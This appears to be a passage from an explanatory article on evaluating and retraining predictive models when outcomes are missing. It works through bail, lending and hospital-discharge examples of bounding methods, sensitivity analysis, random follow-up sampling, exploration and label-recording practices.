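Lakkaraju and colleagues' *contraction* method starts with the most lenient decision-maker. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 while a stricter judge releases 70. A researcher has a model rank the lenient judge's 90 releases by risk, then removes the riskiest 20. The remaining 70 were all released, so their outcomes are known. If 7 of them fail to return to court and 10 of the stricter judge's 70 do, the model seems to choose better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

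The comparison is misleading if judges receive different kinds of cases. It also can't evaluate a model that would release more than 90 defendants. And it somewhat favors the model, because the lenient judge has already excluded ten people, perhaps for reasons missing from the file. For the hospital, contraction could use results from the doctors who order the most scans to estimate what the missing scans would have shown. It couldn't recover the outcomes of the 470 silent patients, because those went missing after the decision.

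D'Amour explains a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gets tighter bounds from a randomised trial. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants to strict or lenient loan officers, and a model would approve 60 of every 100 applicants in each group. The strict officers approve 40 of their 60, and 38 repay while 2 default. The lenient officers approve 42 of their 60, and 32 repay while 10 default. The two groups are alike apart from chance, so in either group at least 38 of the 60 would repay and at least 10 would default. The model's approvals would therefore include between 10 and 22 defaults. The lenient officers' records alone would give a range of 10 to 28.

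Agreement among experts can also substitute for a missing outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) trains a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of a decision that would reveal its outcome, the paper treats the experts' judgement as correct and uses it as the label.

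They tested this on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the outcome is whether the child is placed outside the home within two years. The extra labels did not change overall accuracy on the real data, probably because there were few calls that staff were almost certain to reject. The labels did help in a partly simulated version with many more such calls, but that version assumed that staff were right to reject them.

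Experts can also agree and be wrong. If doctors almost never scan patients who have back pain and no other symptoms, this method would label all of them free of spinal abscess. The label would be right for nearly every patient but wrong for the few who have an abscess, and those are the cases the model most needs to learn from. De-Arteaga and colleagues left the problem of shared mistakes for future work.

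### Adding medical knowledge

A reliable error rate from elsewhere can narrow the bounds. If a regional study had found errors in 6% of similar discharges, the hospital could expect 60 errors in its 1,000 and therefore about 30 among the 470 with missing outcomes, though it still wouldn't know which discharges had them.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) build this kind of knowledge into a statistical model in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*. They assume that the overall rate of a disease is known, and that some characteristics affect a doctor's testing decision only by changing the patient's risk. For example, two patients with the same cancer risk should be equally likely to get a test even if one is taller.

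They applied the model to 54,746 younger women in UK Biobank, a large health study. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers used national statistics to set the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the women without a mammogram. In simulations, both assumptions generally made the estimates more accurate. With real patients, an error in the overall rate would carry over to the estimates for untested women, and the national rate may not fit UK Biobank's volunteers, who may be healthier than the general public.

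The method is harder to apply to missed diagnoses. Public health agencies publish rates for many diseases, but the rate of diagnostic error depends heavily on how reviewers define an error and where they look for it.

### Stating how different the silent cases might be

If the hospital doesn't have a good outside figure, it can use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how the answer changes as the silent cases are assumed to differ more from the known ones. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends using knowledge of the field to set a limit on this difference and reporting the resulting bounds.

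Mansouri expresses the limit as a number, Γ (gamma). If Γ is 2, the odds of an error among silent patients are between half and twice the odds among known patients with the same characteristics. The hospital has 30 known errors and 500 known successes, so the known odds are 0.06. If the hospital treats all patients as having the same characteristics, the bounds are:

| Γ | Error rate among the silent 470 | Error rate among all 1,000 |
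|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 2.9% to 10.7% | 4.4% to 8.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% to 23.1% | 3.6% to 13.8% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 3.0% to 50.0% |

The hospital can also work backwards from the error rate at which it would stop using the model. If that rate were 10% of discharges, exceeding it would require more than 70 errors among the silent patients, which is possible only if Γ is above 2.9. The hospital can then judge whether silent patients could have almost three times the odds of an error, which they could if errors send patients elsewhere.

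The records can't show which value of Γ is right. A low value gives a narrow range that may not include the truth, and a high one may give a range too wide to be useful.

### Comparing models with incomplete outcomes

Missing outcomes can prevent a developer from telling which of two models is better. Mansouri studies *tail risk*, a model's average loss on its worst predictions, such as the worst 5%. Tail risk is useful when a few large mistakes matter more than many small ones, but the largest mistakes may be among the cases with missing outcomes.

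In an extreme example, outcomes are known for only a quarter of patients, and half of that quarter came to harm. One model predicts that no patient will come to harm and another predicts that every patient will, so each is wrong about half of the known patients. The first model is far better if all the other patients are well, and far worse if they all came to harm.

Mansouri also used 2012 data from LendingClub, an online lender, with 390,644 applications and 53,367 known repayment outcomes. Of the three models, the one trained with extra weight on defaults had the lowest tail risk on accepted loans. It had the highest when Mansouri estimated tail risk for all applicants, at 0.813 compared with 0.805 and 0.733. This reversal is uncertain because 180,903 applicants had credit scores below the lender's minimum and none of them got a loan, so their estimates are extrapolations.

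In a second experiment, Mansouri took loans with known outcomes and hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, hiding defaults and repayments at different rates. With Γ set to 1, which assumes no hidden difference, the method ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With Γ set to 3, the value used to hide the outcomes, and tail risk measured on the worst 5%, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left 23 undecided. A developer would not normally know the right value of Γ, but the experiment shows that assuming no hidden difference can produce definite but wrong rankings.

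Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, look for changes that improve a decision rule whatever the missing outcomes are. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups, and fairness by the difference between the groups' approval rates. They first assume that the existing rule was right in every case with a missing outcome, which is the assumption most favorable to that rule. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, it is better under any other assumption about those outcomes.

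Suppose the existing rule rejects one type of applicant. Loan officers still accepted 70 of 100 such applicants in each group, and 60 of those 70 repaid. Even if all 30 rejected applicants would have defaulted, 60 of the 100 would repay and 40 would not, so a rule that accepted this type would make fewer mistakes than the existing one. The numbers are the same in both groups, so the change would not widen the gap between their approval rates if this type makes up an equal share of each group.

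This method requires no assumption about the missing outcomes, but it works only when the known outcomes are enough to settle the decision. It would rarely help with missed emergencies, because it treats an unnecessary admission and a missed emergency as equally bad. With 30 known errors in 1,000 discharges, it would recommend admitting patients only if it found a type of patient for whom known errors outnumbered all other discharges. The October 2026 draft proves the result mathematically and leaves applications to real data for later.

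### Borrowing from a health system with fuller records

Some health systems both insure and treat their patients, so they see most of the care that follows a discharge. A hospital with incomplete records could use one of these systems as a comparison. Suppose the comparison system finds errors in 5% of discharges of patients who live nearby and 8% of those who live far away. The first hospital discharged 500 of each, so it would expect 25 and 40 errors. It recorded 20 and 10, which implies capture probabilities of 80% and 25%. A developer needs these probabilities to correct the ranking of the two groups.

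The estimate depends on similar patients having the same error rate in both places. That may be false even if their ages and symptoms match. Members of an integrated system may have a regular doctor who catches problems early, and distance from the hospital may matter less to them. The hospitals' decisions also differ if only one uses the model.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes a method for estimating a model's performance in a population with no recorded outcomes. It corrects both for missing outcomes in the original population and for differences between the two populations. It combines weighting with predicted outcomes in a *doubly robust* estimate, which generally needs only one of the two to be right. But unrecorded differences between patients can make both wrong.

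A system with nearly complete records would also be a good place to test corrections. Researchers could hide the outcomes that an ordinary hospital would miss, apply each correction, and compare its estimates with the full records, as Mansouri did with loans. If weighting failed there, a hospital with fewer records would have little reason to trust it.

### Following up a random sample

The hospital could instead choose 100 of the 470 silent patients at random and find out what happened to them. If 6 of those discharges were errors, about 28 of the 470 probably were. Adding the 30 known errors gives 58, or 5.8%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 8%. This would narrow the range from 47 percentage points to about 4, without any assumption about why the patients were silent. If errors had made patients go elsewhere and the true rate were 11.9%, the hospital would expect about 19 errors in the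 sample instead of 6.

This works only if the hospital learns the outcome of everyone in the sample. Suppose it reaches 80 patients and finds the same 6 errors. The model could be right about all of the other 20 or wrong about all of them, so the estimate could be anywhere from 5.8% to about 15%, even before allowing for chance. Calling another 100 patients and again reaching only 80 would not solve this. The hospital would do better to look for the missing 20 through relatives, insurers, death records and other hospitals.

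Automated messages are cheap, but many patients don't respond. *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care*, a review of 13 studies, cites one in which 44% of 6,867 patients answered all five questions in an automated call. In another, 87% of 7,246 patients replied to at least one text message. Replying once is easier than answering five questions, so these figures don't show that texting works better than calling. In a smaller study, staff reached 55% of patients by phone and 34% by text.

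Patients with problems may be more willing to answer follow-up questions. AHRQ's *Exploration of an automated approach for receiving patient feedback* (2014) summarises a study of 616 patients who had visited outpatient clinics with acute problems. Callers or an automated system contacted them afterwards to ask whether they had improved. At least 15% had not improved within a week, and more than 60% of those had not contacted any clinician. A clinic therefore could not assume that patients it had not heard from were well, and no other hospital had a record of these patients' problems.

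At least 96% of the patients reached by a live caller completed the call. The completion rate for automated calls was only 48%. After a week, 15% of those who completed a live call had not improved, compared with 36% of those who completed an automated call. AHRQ suggests that the automated system may still have captured problems adequately.

The numbers roughly support this. The system reached about 81 patients, and 39 of them, about half, completed the automated call. If 15% of the 81 had not improved, that would be about 12 patients, close to the 14 who reported no improvement on the call. Most patients with a problem may therefore have completed it. But the two methods were tried on different patients. A developer who took 36% as the rate for all patients would greatly overestimate how often patients failed to improve.

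Follow-up questions also need to cover the diagnosis itself, because a patient who fails to improve has not necessarily been misdiagnosed. *Association of a Callback Program With Emergency Department Revisit Rates* describes an automated questionnaire sent to emergency patients 14 days after discharge. It covered whether they had understood their main health problem, obtained their medicines and seen or arranged to see their own clinician. To find missed emergencies, a hospital should also ask whether another doctor has changed the diagnosis, and then check that doctor's records.

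A hospital can automate much of this work. Willig, Krawitz and colleagues built a system, described in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, that takes patients' details from electronic records, calls the patients and sends a report to their clinicians. For retraining, the software would also need to link each answer to the original visit and the model's advice.

The developer of an AI assistant could similarly ask a random sample of users a few weeks later how the assistant's advice had turned out. The developer would also need experts to check some answers for mistakes that users never noticed.

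### Choosing whom to follow up

Random sampling gives a good estimate of the overall error rate but finds few errors to train on. The hospital can find more by calling a larger share of high-risk patients. Suppose it calls all 50 silent patients it identifies as high-risk and finds 12 errors, then calls a random 50 of the other 420 and finds 2. Each patient in the random sample represents 8.4 patients, so the 2 errors represent about 17. Adding the 12 from the high-risk group and the 30 already known gives a total of about 59 errors, or 5.9%.

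The estimate is about as precise as before, but the hospital now has 14 new errors to learn from instead of 6. The random part is essential because if the hospital called only patients with high predicted risk, it would never find the errors among the rest.

Mansouri's method chooses the missing outcomes to collect that would reduce uncertainty about tail risk the most per dollar spent. To find them, it calculates how uncertain each outcome is and how much the model's loss would differ between the two possible answers. In the loan experiment, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about tail risk, compared with 16% when cases were chosen at random.

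That result applies to one fixed model and one definition of a large loss. Reducing uncertainty about a model's error also doesn't make the model good. A model that gave everyone a 50% risk would have the same squared error whatever happened, so we would know its error exactly, but its predictions would be useless.

Very rare errors remain hard to detect by random sampling. If one silent patient in 1,000 had a spinal abscess, a random sample of 100 silent patients would usually include no cases. A hospital would have to combine its follow-up data with other hospitals' data or search regional records for the diagnosis.

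### Accepting some cases in order to learn

Follow-up can't recover an outcome that never happened, such as the repayment of a loan that the lender refused. *Exploration* means sometimes going against the model's recommendation to see the result.

In the example from Valdrighi and colleagues, a lender wrongly rejects nine applicants in ten because the model gives them a 0.7% chance of repaying. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the lender accepts a random 1% of the 9,000 it would normally reject, and all 90 repay. That would be almost impossible if the model were right, so these 90 loans would expose a mistake that retraining on accepted applicants would never reveal.

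A lender should explore less as it learns. Wei showed that with a limited number of applicant types, the best policy uses a separate threshold for each type and tightens it as outcomes for that type arrive. A lender would therefore keep taking chances on a rare type after it had learned enough about a common one. This policy consistently outperformed the alternatives in experiments on synthetic and real data.

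Exploration raises an ethical problem because someone bears the risk of a decision made partly to gather data. A lender can limit its losses by making small loans, but a borrower who can't repay may also suffer. A court that releases a dangerous defendant puts other people at risk. A hospital should not send home a patient who seems to have a spinal abscess just to see whether the model is right.

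The hospital could more reasonably scan some patients whom the model classifies as safe, but it would need about 1,000 scans to find one abscess, because about 0.1% of patients sent home with non-specific back pain have one. The scans would take up time and equipment, and some would show harmless abnormalities that led to further tests. Calling patients or searching other hospitals' records would usually be better, because an untreated abscess is likely to become apparent.

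Withholding alerts about unnecessary blood tests is easier to justify, because the patient gets a test that the doctor already intended to order. Even then, a hospital should decide in advance how many alerts to withhold, exclude patients for whom another blood draw could be harmful, and submit the plan for ethical review.

### Rules for storing and reporting outcomes

Developers should store "unknown" as a separate value instead of counting a missing outcome as a success. In Chang and Wiens's simulation, models trained with untested patients labelled healthy typically ranked patients much less accurately than models trained without the untested patients. Shen and colleagues recommend evaluating a model separately on cases with known and unknown outcomes, because models that rank the known cases equally well can differ greatly on the unknown ones.

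Leaving missing outcomes blank lets the developer choose a correction later. The record should therefore include why each outcome is missing and, if the hospital took a random sample, each patient's chance of being in it, which is needed to calculate the weights. Patients with blank outcomes don't have to be dropped from training, and dropping them can cause its own errors.

A developer should also state how long it waits before assigning a label. "No known return within 30 days" is more accurate than "success", and it lets the next developer see which errors the label could have missed. Advertising companies have tested waiting periods and models of delay for late purchases. There is less direct evidence for errors discovered elsewhere, so stating the waiting period is a recommendation based on reasoning about delays. The right period depends on the error. For example, 72 hours is usually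 too short for spinal abscess.

When a late outcome arrives, the developer should change the label and retrain on the corrected case. Advertisers' experiments with late purchases support this rule. Keeping the old label and the date of the change would let the developer check which label the model had learned from at the time.

Finally, developers should report the estimated capture rate beside the model's accuracy. This recommendation is based on arithmetic rather than a trial. In the follow-up example, the hospital had recorded 30 of about 58 errors, a capture rate of 52%. Suppose that with a new version of the model, the hospital recorded only 24 errors and the capture rate fell to 35%. Recorded errors would have fallen by 20%, but actual errors would have risen from about 58 to about 69.

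The hospital would need a new follow-up sample to notice the change, and 100 calls would be too few to reliably distinguish 58 errors from 69. It could call more patients or combine samples from several quarters. A developer that replaces its model several times a day could not measure each version's capture rate this way, and would have to follow up a sample drawn from many versions together.
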